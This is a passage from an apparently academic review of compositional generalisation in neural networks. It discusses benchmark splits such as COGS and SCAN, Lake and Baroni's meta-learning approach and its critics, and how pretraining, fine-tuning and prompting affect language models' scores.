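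Negation caused little extra difficulty. After training with "one", the Transformer scored 26.8% on new combinations with adjectives and 23.1% when the sentence was also negative. With adverbs, it scored higher on negative sentences (50.7%) than on the rest (36.2%). Yanaka and colleagues think negation caused little difficulty because the training set already contained it. They attribute the low scores on adjectives to word order, since an adjective separates the quantifier from the noun, while an adverb comes at the end.

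### The dispute over modified subjects

The modified-subject case in COGS ("The cake on the table burned") has the same form as the dog split. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue that the COGS case is not a well-posed problem. They describe its target as "ambiguous or even contradicted by the training data", and contrast the case with an easy lexical one, which they think needs only one generalisation that the training data support well.

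They give three kinds of evidence, which Moisio and colleagues summarise in a reply:

- A lexical case becomes harder if the tested word shares fewer contexts with other words of its class.
- The structural case becomes easier if the training set includes some of the test sentences.
- Pretrained language models, which have seen modified subjects in ordinary text but not these test sentences, have no trouble with it.

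Moisio and colleagues answer that these results show only that the structural case is harder than the lexical one. This seems right, because worked examples or relevant experience would also make a difficult problem with a clear answer easier. The argument about random draws supports Jabbar and colleagues better. If modified subjects were part of the language, a large random sample should contain some, so a learner who sees none has a reason to conclude that they aren't.

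The reply also depends on whether the condition is sufficient or necessary for fairness. Geiger and colleagues present it as "sufficient", but soon call it a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues accept that a training set which meets the condition is fair, but deny that a reasonable test must meet it. Their experiments support them. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set let a Transformer handle most modified subjects, even though training still contained no subject with a prepositional phrase and the lookup learner would have failed every time. But the Transformer's near-zero score after training on the original set also suggests that Jabbar and colleagues are right that this set gives an ordinary network too little evidence for the intended grammar.

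Taken literally, the condition would also exclude the lexical cases. Moisio and colleagues read it as allowing a new noun as an object, because the logical forms of all simple noun phrases have the same shape. However, the logical form of "The baby liked the hedgehog" contains the word "hedgehog", so the object's value must identify the hedgehog. No training example has that value as an object, so a plain table has no entry for it. To pass the test, the learner must store a pattern with a slot that any noun can fill. The two sides then disagree about whether the data support a slot for nouns alone or for all noun phrases.

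Moisio and colleagues justify the broader category by pointing to what human readers can understand. In their example sentence, the subject is a long clause about how a hedgehog ate most of a cake and then went to sleep in a burrow she had dug last summer, and the rest is "impressed Noah". Few readers are likely to have seen a subject with exactly this structure, but they understand the sentence. Moisio and colleagues consider it fair to expect the same of networks, since the tests are meant to measure human-like generalisation.

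But these readers already know English, like the adults in Kim and Smolensky's experiment, so the example doesn't show what people would conclude from a training set like that of COGS. Jabbar and colleagues can use the same example to support their claim that pretraining removes the ambiguity without defeating the purpose of the test, since a pretrained network resembles an experienced reader more closely than a randomly initialised network does.

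The dispute therefore depends on whether it is fair to expect a learner to prefer broad categories before the data favour them, and on whether people without relevant experience do so. If the test is meant to measure this preference, among other things, modified subjects are a reasonable way to test it. A score of zero then shows that the network lacks the preference, but not whether it could apply the intended rule after better training.

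### Five properties under one name

A fair test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Hupkes and colleagues argue that researchers have used "compositional" for several properties, and they separate five. They test neural networks for all five using commands that edit strings of symbols. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" swaps the first and last symbols of F G H, repeats I J, and joins the results to give H G F I J I J. The data set has about 100,000 commands with their outputs, and its commands resemble English sentences in length and depth of nesting.

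- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. The test uses four pairs of operations, such as "swap repeat", that never occur next to each other in training.
- Productivity is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. Training commands contain at most eight operations and test commands at least nine.
- Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning unchanged. Hupkes and colleagues gave four operations a second name and checked whether the network's output stayed the same when they switched names.
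- Localism means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts. The test compares the network's answer to a whole command with the answer it reaches one operation at a time.
- Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed". A few pairs of operations received irregular outputs, and the test measures how often the network gives the regular output instead.

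In the localism test, the experimenter has the network work through a command such as "echo append C , prepend B , A" one function at a time, starting with the innermost part, "prepend B , A", which should give A B. The experimenter replaces that part with the network's answer and asks for "append C , A B", which should give C A B. Then "echo" repeats the last symbol, giving C A B B. The network passes if its output for the whole command matches its step-by-step output, even if both are wrong.

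The table gives the results in per cent. The scores for substitutivity and localism are shares of matching outputs, and the score for overgeneralisation is the highest share of exceptions that received the regular output at any one point in training. The other scores are shares of correct outputs.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79 | 85 | 92 |
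| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, both names equally common | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Substitutivity, new name only in one-operation commands | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 68 | 79 | 88 |

The Transformer does best on every test except localism, where the convolutional network leads. Hupkes and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for the architectures in general, since they tried only one configuration of each. The differences between tests are more informative. Every test command in the random split was new, yet scores were 20 to 29 points higher than on the systematicity test. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn common pairs of operations as single units, which would help only with pairs that appeared in training.

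Some of the scores also mix several abilities. In the harder substitutivity test, the Transformer's 90% could mean that it treats the two names as synonyms, or that it has learned each of them correctly on its own. The second explanation is ruled out in cases where at least one output was wrong, and in those cases the outputs matched only 34% of the time. In the localism test, most mistakes occurred when an intermediate step produced a string of more than five symbols, the maximum length that any operation had received directly in training. A network could handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer is the same. The low localism scores are therefore partly failures to generalise to longer strings.

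Overgeneralisation is even harder to interpret as a score, because a learner should eventually accept the exceptions. The Transformer and the convolutional network generally applied the rule first and learned the exceptions later. But when exceptions made up only 0.01% of the relevant cases, the Transformer and the LSTM never learned them. At 0.5%, none of the networks overgeneralised much. The same architecture can therefore seem to favour rules or memorisation, depending on how many exceptions there are.

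### Whether the tests agree

If several tests measure the same ability, they should roughly agree on which models have more of it. Social scientists use such comparisons to assess construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, applied this check to 18 splits of four data sets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a collection of database questions written by people. On each split, they ranked six models, including LSTMs, a Transformer trained from scratch, and the pretrained BART and T5.

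To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's *τ*. For every pair of models, one checks whether the two splits put them in the same order. Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average between different splits was 0.22, which means that two splits put only about 61% of model pairs in the same order on average. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Random variation between training runs explains little of this disagreement, because a split compared with itself across runs averaged 0.76. T5 and BART scored similarly on the new cases in COGS (82.9% and 78.6%) but very differently on SCAN's "jump" split (95.0% and 0.4%).

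The choice of data affected the ranking at least as much as the property that the split was designed to test. Agreement averaged only 0.32 between splits of the same type on different data, and 0.38 between different types of split on the same data. For splits that test longer sequences, which all four data sets have, the average was 0.16, and agreement between SCAN and GeoQuery was slightly negative, at −0.09. Hupkes and colleagues' distinctions suggest that splits disagree because they test different properties, but that alone would not explain the low agreement between splits of the same type.

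Splits of the two data sets written by people agreed better, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.22 for splits of SCAN and COGS. This may mean that natural questions measure compositional generalisation more consistently, but the splits could also agree because they measure something else. Model rankings on GeoQuery's standard split, which doesn't require new combinations, were similar to those on two of Spider's compositional splits, with agreement values of 0.84 and 0.83. General skill at translating questions into database queries would produce this agreement.

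Pretraining is another possible source of agreement between tests, because the data used to pretrain BART and T5 already contained many of the English words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words with nonsense strings in some of the splits, accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for the others. Average agreement among the altered splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but excluding SCAN, it rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. Familiar words thus inflated the pretrained models' scores, but replacing them did little to increase agreement between the tests.

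Moisio and colleagues conclude that experimenters can't isolate compositional generalisation by removing everything else from a data set, since any test has to use some particular vocabulary, notation and range of constructions. They propose measuring the effects of these factors and controlling for them when comparing models. Until someone does this for a given test, its rankings are evidence of how models compare on that kind of data, but only weak evidence of which would generalise better elsewhere.

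## Networks trained on many small grammars

When a training set fits more than one rule, a learner has to rely on preferences it already has. Lake and Baroni (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023) tried to give a network suitable preferences in advance. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains one network on many small artificial grammars so that it can interpret a new one from examples in its input. They gave people and networks the same task, and concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks can't explain systematicity.

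### A language of coloured discs

Each grammar translates nonsense words into rows of coloured discs. Four of the words stand for one colour each, and three stand for operations on the discs around them. In one version that Lake and Baroni give, "dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. The learner sees 14 study examples. Four of them give the colours, and others show what the operations do:

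- "dax wif" is yellow, yellow, yellow. So "wif" repeats the disc before it three times.
- "fep zup dax" is red, yellow, red. So "zup" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it.
- "blicket kiki fep" is red, pink. So "kiki" swaps what stands on its two sides.

The learner then has to translate new strings, called queries. One of them is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif":

1. The order of the operations matters, and a study example settles it. "Fep zup dax kiki blicket" is pink, red, yellow, red. If "zup" applied last, the answer would be red, pink, yellow, red. So "kiki" applies last, to everything on its left and everything on its right.
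2. On the left, "gazzer zup fep" gives green, red, green.
3. On the right, "dax wif" gives yellow, yellow, yellow.
4. "Kiki" swaps the two, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, green, red, green.

The query is difficult for two reasons. "Gazzer" appears only by itself in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN. The answer also has six discs, while no study example has more than four.

### How people did

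Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The participants learned each operation from two examples, then studied examples that combined operations, and answered ten queries in all. The examples stayed on the screen, so the task didn't depend on memory. Each participant had a different assignment of words to colours and operations.

People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any study example. Someone guessing a two-disc answer at random from the six available colours would be right 2.8% of the time. Lake and Baroni discarded answers from stages in which a participant had failed to reproduce the study examples within three attempts, so the figures cover only answers from people who had learned the examples.

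People's errors also followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, people gave one disc for each word, as if "wif" were another colour. Of the errors on queries with "kiki", 23.3% left the discs in word order instead of swapping them. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave one disc per word, in word order, and answered each instruction differently.

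These experiments provide the kind of measurement that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper lacked. They support a moderate version of its premise, since most answers followed the rules, even for a word that people had seen only once, by itself. But people also have habits that sometimes conflict with the rules.

### Training on 100,000 episodes

The network is an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Its training consists of 100,000 episodes, which it goes through 50 times. Each episode works as follows:

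1. A program makes up a grammar, with four colour words and three operations. An operation can take one or two arguments and rearrange or repeat them.
2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples and 10 queries.
3. It joins each query to all the study examples in one long string, with special symbols to separate them, and the network reads this string.
4. The training procedure compares the network's answer with the target and adjusts the weights.

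"Dax" can mean yellow in one episode and an operation in the next, so it helps the network to learn a general way of working out meanings from the study examples rather than storing them in its weights. At test, the weights stay fixed, and the network receives a grammar that Lake and Baroni kept out of training.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two learners in one network. The outer learner is the training procedure, and the test is similar to the problems it has already covered. The inner learner is whatever process in the trained network extracts rules from the study examples, and the test gives it a combination that those examples don't contain. An inner learner can therefore generalise compositionally even if the outer one can't.

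The main version of MLC was also trained to make the kinds of mistakes people make, such as giving one disc per word. These mistakes were the targets for 20% of the training queries. Another version was trained only on correct answers.

### Comparing networks, grammars and people

The main version, when it gave its most probable answer, got every query right in the best of ten training runs and averaged 92.9% across all ten. An ordinary Transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got no query right in any of ten runs, even when Lake and Baroni chose the most favourable moment to stop training.

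Lake and Baroni also drew answers at random from the best network's probabilities, to imitate a group of people. These answers were right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% for people. The match is weak evidence, because they had set the share of wrong targets to reflect the human error rate. The kinds of error matched less well. Answers with one disc per word made up 56.3% of the network's errors, more than twice the human share.

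A stricter comparison uses the probability that each model assigned to the answers people produced. The table shows the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Ten queries | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random discs | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary Transformer | −1,264.7 | – |
| Correct grammar with random slips | −538.8 | – |
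| Symbolic model with human-like habits | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC, trained only to copy study examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| MLC, correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC, main version | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the ten queries, the main version of MLC and the symbolic model with human-like biases did equally well. These results therefore don't favour a network over a grammar that includes a description of people's typical errors. MLC did much better on the guessing task, but it had trained on other participants' answers to that task, while the symbolic model had three fixed biases. This shows that MLC is easy to fit to human behaviour, which is useful for modelling, but it is less clear that the mind works the same way.

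Lake and Baroni also gave the task to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model in 2023. It got 58% of the queries right when they presented all ten together and sorted the examples and queries by length. Accuracy fell to 39% when they asked one query at a time, and to 14% when they kept the queries together but put the examples and queries in random order.

### SCAN, COGS and other tasks

SCAN and COGS each have only one language, so Lake and Baroni made many versions of each language by exchanging words. In an episode based on SCAN, "jump" might mean WALK and "left" might mean RUN. The network has to work out the current meanings from ten study examples. At test, the words have their original meanings, and one study example in the "jump" split always shows that "jump" means JUMP. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

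| Test | Ordinary Transformer | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9 | 100.0 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9 | 99.1 |

These scores depend partly on knowledge the designers supplied. For COGS, Lake and Baroni specified which words are common nouns, which are names, and which belong to two classes of verbs. They think a learner could find such classes from the contexts in which words occur. They mostly exchanged words within a class, but occasionally replaced a common noun and its article with a name, to teach the network that the two are interchangeable. In SCAN, exchanging words also puts "jump" into longer training commands, though usually with a different meaning. This gives the network practice that the original split was designed to withhold, much as data augmentation would.

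MLC got nothing right on SCAN's longer outputs or on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to productivity, the ability to generalise beyond the size of the training examples, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. This is reasonable for longer outputs and deeper nesting, but not for sentences with modified subjects, which are no longer than the training sentences. A more direct explanation is that exchanging words never puts a phrase into a new role, so the network was not trained for this kind of generalisation.

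Later studies extended MLC beyond words and discs. According to *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), a Transformer trained with MLC learned to combine visual functions almost as accurately as people. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, in *Compositional-ARC*, taught a network of 5.7 million weights to combine movements and rotations of shapes. It did better than much larger language models of the time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network handled new combinations of colours and animals and, like people, learned better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed. Each network had, though, trained on many tasks of the kind it was tested on.

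### The claim to have met the challenge

Lake and Baroni write that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". A single systematic network wouldn't be enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that such networks could exist. The better argument is that the training method, MLC, typically turns a standard Transformer with no symbolic components into a learner that can handle grammars it has never seen. Wovdt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue against Lake and Baroni's claim in the position paper *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, but they accept that a method which reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Lake and Baroni can also argue that people aren't perfectly systematic, so a model that reproduces both their successes and their errors may describe them better than a flawless grammar does.

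Some critics object that the networks don't behave systematically. A separate objection is that the challenge was never about behaviour, so even perfectly systematic behaviour wouldn't meet it.

### Tests of the released network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a network that Lake and Baroni had released, the best of those trained only on correct answers. They kept the 14 study examples, generated 100 new query strings, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under some assignments, and 25 under none.

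One of the failures differs only in its first word from a query that Lake and Baroni had used. In the vocabulary above, the original query is "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the new one is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The network handled the original under the same assignments, but it answered the new query correctly in only 46% of 4,320 trials. In another 24%, its answer was what results from applying "zup" last, which the study examples rule out. The answers in the remaining 30% don't fit any way of grouping the words.

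Accuracy on this string also depended on the colour assigned to the held-out word, which appears only by itself in the study examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The rules are the same for every colour, so a learner that applied them would do equally well with each. This difference is stronger evidence against rule-following than the low average is, because a learner that consistently applied a wrong rule could also have a low average.

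Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "wif" from "three times" to other numbers. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or to output it just once. In training, every operation had produced two to eight discs.

The failure with nine may have little to do with rules. No answer in training had more than eight discs, so the network had never had to write a ninth. But this can't explain the failure with one, where the answers are shorter. The network even failed when it only had to copy the answer from its input, because the query was identical to a study example.

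The results seem to conflict with an earlier experiment by Lake and Baroni, in which their three best networks all scored over 99% on 26 operations that never occurred in training. However, each of those operations had the maximum length of eight. One, for example, arranged two colours in a row of eight discs in a new order. The networks could therefore learn a complicated new operation if its length was familiar, but the released network couldn't learn even the simplest possible operation of an unfamiliar length.

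To test how much depends on the training episodes, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of operations. When they left out operations that produce four discs, the network couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although it had trained on shorter and longer operations. When all lengths from two to eight were equally common, the network struggled to generalise at all. Lake and Baroni report that some training runs fail anyway, so this result might reflect a bad run. The failure at four discs is harder to explain that way, because it matches what was missing from training.

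### A second set of tests

Wovdt and colleagues examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. In 179 of them, the same three operations had already appeared together in training, ignoring which words named them. A high score on these episodes could therefore come partly from recognising familiar combinations, but not entirely, because the networks also succeeded with the 26 new operations.

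On the three worst episodes, the network scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "three times". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "three times", and showed six discs of the same colour. Several other examples showed that the word for "three times" tripled a disc, so the word for "twice" had to double the result.

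This evidence is weaker than Goodale and Mascarenhas's. The three episodes are the worst of 200, and the average score on such episodes was about 95%. Wovdt and colleagues also seem to have tested the main version of MLC, which had learned to give wrong answers to about a fifth of the queries, so we should expect some inconsistency. But a score of 41% is far below what its training targets would produce.

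### Replies to the behavioural objection

Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the study examples, which they had kept fixed, might explain their results. When they shuffled the examples, accuracy on the "dax zup gazzer" string rose from 46% to 64%, and the range across colours rose to 41–76%. The original figures therefore understate what the network can do. But Lake and Baroni had shuffled the examples in training, so the network had practised with many different orders, and a learner that had extracted the rules would not be affected by the order. The gap between colours also remained large after shuffling.

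Another reply is that people make mistakes too. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a person can have a systematic ability and still make mistakes when using it, for example when tired or distracted. That explanation doesn't apply to the network they tested, which Lake and Baroni had trained without any human errors and described as perfectly systematic.

However, nobody has tested people on the new strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and expect them to have no difficulty with "four times" after seeing other numbers. This is plausible, especially for the effect of colour, but people got almost a fifth of the original queries wrong. Repeating the original experiment with new strings and new meanings for "wif" would be enough for a direct comparison.

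Lake and Baroni also compared people and networks on a task outside the range of training. They gave 22 people puzzles such as "If 'dax' is red, what is 'zup'?" People gave the new word a new meaning in 68.2% of answers, but did so less often when other examples showed two words with the same meaning. The MLC network trained for both earlier tasks gave the new word a new meaning 98.0% of the time, regardless of the other examples. A network trained on the participants' own answers matched them closely, at 68.6%. MLC therefore resembled people on this new task only after training on it.

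Lake and Baroni had already conceded part of this in 2023, when they wrote that meta-learning alone won't help with episodes unlike those in training. Irie and Lake make the same concession in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). They argue that ordinary training gives networks neither a reason to generalise compositionally nor practice at it, and that meta-learning supplies both, but only for problems similar to the practice problems. They don't respond directly to the criticisms of MLC. Their position is compatible with the failures on repeating a disc once or nine times, but it doesn't explain why accuracy depended on the colour of the held-out word, because those queries used familiar operations, words and colours.

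### Whether behaviour was the issue

Goodale and Mascarenhas's other objection is that Lake and Baroni never say how MLC guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it when it appears. This objection would stand even if the network had answered all 100 strings correctly, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds that can think one thought can always think structurally related ones.

The version of MLC trained only to copy supports this objection. It had the same architecture and study examples, but its training never required it to generalise beyond those examples, and it predicted people's answers worse than an ordinary Transformer did. The same architecture can therefore produce systematic or unsystematic learners, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said of the networks of the 1980s. Lake and Baroni agree that systematicity comes from the training episodes and is not inherent in their architecture.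 The experimenters wrote the grammars used to generate those episodes, and the same procedure could train a network on unsystematic languages instead.

A supporter of MLC can answer that people may be systematic because of what they have practised. If everyone grows up having to use new words in new combinations, everyone will become systematic, even if the architecture of the brain permits other outcomes. Russin and colleagues suggest that human compositionality may arise in this way, from experience or evolution, and may be limited to the kinds of problem that either has prepared people for. This would explain why unsystematic minds don't occur, but only as a result of human history and development. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the stronger conclusion that systematicity is a law about minds, although they offered little evidence for it.

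The idea that people become systematic through practice also needs evidence. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that training on thousands of related grammars does not realistically describe childhood. Irie and Lake point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, which fits the idea. However, they knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has.

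## Pretrained language models on the same tests

A train-test split controls what a network has learned before the test only if the network had no earlier training. A pretrained language model has already learned from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. COGS presents "hedgehog" once in training, as a subject, and then tests it as an object. But the web pages on which Google pretrained T5 almost certainly include sentences that use the word as an object, such as ones in which somebody sees or feeds a hedgehog.

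Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing words. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children an imaginary creature called a "wug", then two of them, and asked the children to complete "There are two ...". Children who answered "wugs" must have used a rule for plurals, because they couldn't have remembered the plural of a word they had never heard.

A model's pretraining data may also include the test itself, which researchers call contamination. SCAN has been online with its answers since 2018, and COGS since 2020. Contamination is separate from exposure to the withheld words, since the pretraining data could include every English use of "hedgehog" without including any COGS logical forms.

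### Replacing the withheld words

Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky measured the effect of exposure in 2022. They took the words that COGS restricts in training, such as "hedgehog", and replaced them with words that T5 could not have seen. They then fine-tuned T5, which means that they continued its training on the COGS training set. They made the replacements in two ways:

- Invented strings, such as "bahufowu". They searched T5's pretraining text to make sure that the strings didn't occur there. T5 splits an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces that it knows, and it has a vector for each piece from pretraining.
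- New vocabulary entries. Each word became a single new symbol with its own vector, which had played no part in pretraining.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column covers new sentences that use the restricted words in the same roles as in training, such as "hedgehog" as a subject.

| Restricted words | All new cases | Lexical cases only | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
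| Original English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New entries, random starting vectors | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New entries, average of existing vectors | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points based on the invented strings and by about 51 points based on the best result with new entries.

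The last column complicates the first of these estimates, because T5 did no better with invented strings in familiar roles than in new ones. The strings were harder for it in both. The drop is therefore good evidence that T5's original score depended on familiar words, but weak evidence that it depended on having read "hedgehog" as an object.

T5 usually handled the new entries with random vectors in their old roles and usually failed with them in new ones. About 97% of its outputs on the lexical cases contained at least one of these words, so it wasn't simply unable to write them. Pretraining itself seems to cause some of the failures. A smaller T5 with random starting weights scored 74.9% with new entries, while the same architecture scored 27.9% after full pretraining. Perhaps a pretrained network has adapted to the vectors of its existing vocabulary and handles others poorly. If so, we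 can't infer from the lowest scores what a pretrained model would do without exposure. They are still evidence against the idea that T5 applies a rule to nouns in general, since such a rule would work however the network represents the noun.

Sun and colleagues extended this method to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" split, and the nonsense words lowered only the pretrained models' scores. The other networks' scores were expected to remain stable, because a network trained from scratch starts with no information about either "hedgehog" or "bahufowu". Their stability shows that the altered tests are not harder in themselves, but the experiment can't separate the effect of exposure to the withheld uses from that of general familiarity with the words.

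Earlier scores with and without pretraining therefore effectively come from different tests. The largest T5 scored 98.3% on SCAN's "jump" split and an LSTM scored 0.1%, but only the LSTM had to learn from the SCAN training set alone that "jump" behaves like "walk".

Exposure to particular words can't be the whole benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on programming code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although they would have seen few of the tests' English words in pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores, so the useful knowledge seems to be something that English shares with other languages and with code.

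### Fine-tuning on the suite

Fine-tuning keeps the original design, in which a model is trained on the suite's training set and tested on the withheld combinations. Fu and Liu compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the 2024 language models whose SCAN scores were given earlier. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct output symbol by symbol. Reinforcement learning lets the model write complete answers and rewards the good ones.

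For each training input, the model samples eight answers. If answer *i* receives reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the eight rewards have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the advantages are about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Fu and Liu found that training was unstable when they began with reinforcement learning, so they put a supervised stage first.

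They also tried a second reward that gives partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern. In the pattern for "jump twice and turn left", the first two actions are the same and the third is different. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | SCAN, longer outputs | COGS | GeoQuery, new query patterns | CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 11.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 81.1 |
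| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 18.5 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama, partial credit | 23.4 | 82.9 | 52.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 18.4 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 22.7 | 83.2 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, partial credit | 21.8 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though mostly by two to four points. Fu and Liu also gave the model ten attempts at each longer SCAN command. After supervised training, the first attempt was right for 11.0% of the commands, and at least one of the ten was right for 23.8%. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. The model had become much more likely to be right on its first attempt, but it could solve hardly any additional commands within ten attempts.

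That ceiling is close to 19.8%, the score of a network that fails only on commands with "around" and "thrice" together. The figures would fit a model that still fails on this one combination, though Fu and Liu don't break their results down this way.

It is unclear which COGS test set Fu and Liu used. They list 3,000 test sentences, the size of the set with familiar sentence types, while the set with new cases has 21,000. But their scores of 81% to 84% would be oddly low for familiar types, so they may have used a sample of the new cases. If so, their scores are just below the 85.7% that a model would get by solving every lexical case and no structural one.

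On CFQ, both models scored around 80%, compared with 17.9% for a Transformer trained from scratch in 2019. The study did not control for what the models had seen in pretraining, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from better generalisation rather than prior knowledge of the query language or of CFQ itself. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because the methods start from the same pretrained model.

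### Prompting with examples

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model reads some examples in its input and then answers a new case, so those examples play the role of the training set.

The best-known results date from 2022, when researchers at Google introduced least-to-most prompting. They gave a model one set of worked examples of breaking a long SCAN command into shorter ones, and another set of 14 examples of translating commands. The model translated the shortest part first, then used each answer to translate the next part. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got more than 99% right this way, even on the split with longer outputs, compared with 16% when it only wrote out its reasoning before answering. A version for CFQ, in which the model first parsed each question, averaged about 95% on the maximum-divergence splits.

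Contamination probably doesn't explain the jump from 16% to 99%, because the same model had the same knowledge of SCAN in both conditions. But the worked examples in the prompt showed the model where to divide a command, which is a large part of what a network trained on SCAN has to learn. They also let it write repetitions in shorthand, as in "JUMP" * 3, so it didn't have to produce long sequences of actions. Because the prompt supplied these parts of the solution, the result shows that the model could follow a compositional procedure, but not that it would have found one without help.

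Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 language models without giving them such a procedure. Each prompt contained five to eight examples for SCAN, ten for COGS and 14 for MiniSCAN. MiniSCAN has the same design as the disc task on which GPT-4 got at most 58% right, but uses invented words for both the commands and the outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | SCAN | MiniSCAN | COGS |
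|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.9 | 16.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| Average of 16 models, direct answers | 62.8 | 20.9 | 19.7 |
| Average of 16 models, reasoning first | 60.0 | 17.2 | 14.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored nine points higher than GPT-4o on SCAN but nineteen points lower on MiniSCAN. A high score with English commands is therefore a poor guide to how well a model works out rules for invented ones. Zheng and colleagues note that SCAN may be contaminated, which could explain part of the difference. SCAN is also easier for a model that already knows what "jump twice" means.

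Low COGS scores are not strong evidence against generalisation either. Ten sentences can't cover all the conventions of the notation, and a model that hasn't seen the label `nmod` has no way to guess it. The examples were also sampled from a COGS test file, with no word or structure deliberately withheld.

The lower scores with reasoning are surprising. Zheng and colleagues found that models were worse at stating the rules than at applying rules they were given. On MiniSCAN, six models gave the right answer in 16.7% of cases, but stated the right rules and applied them correctly in only 5.3%. In one example, a model misdescribed the word for swapping but still answered correctly. This is limited evidence, because every word in the query was the same, so swapping them made no difference.

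Three models trained to reason at length did no better on COGS. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 24.0%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and models have since improved so much that the scores are only of historical interest.

### Scoring minimal pairs

Another approach avoids both training and prompting. The experimenter writes sentences that differ in one grammatically important respect and checks which one the model finds more probable. The usual measure is surprisal, defined for a word *w* in context *C* as

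$$S(w\mid C)=-\log_2 p(w\mid C).$$

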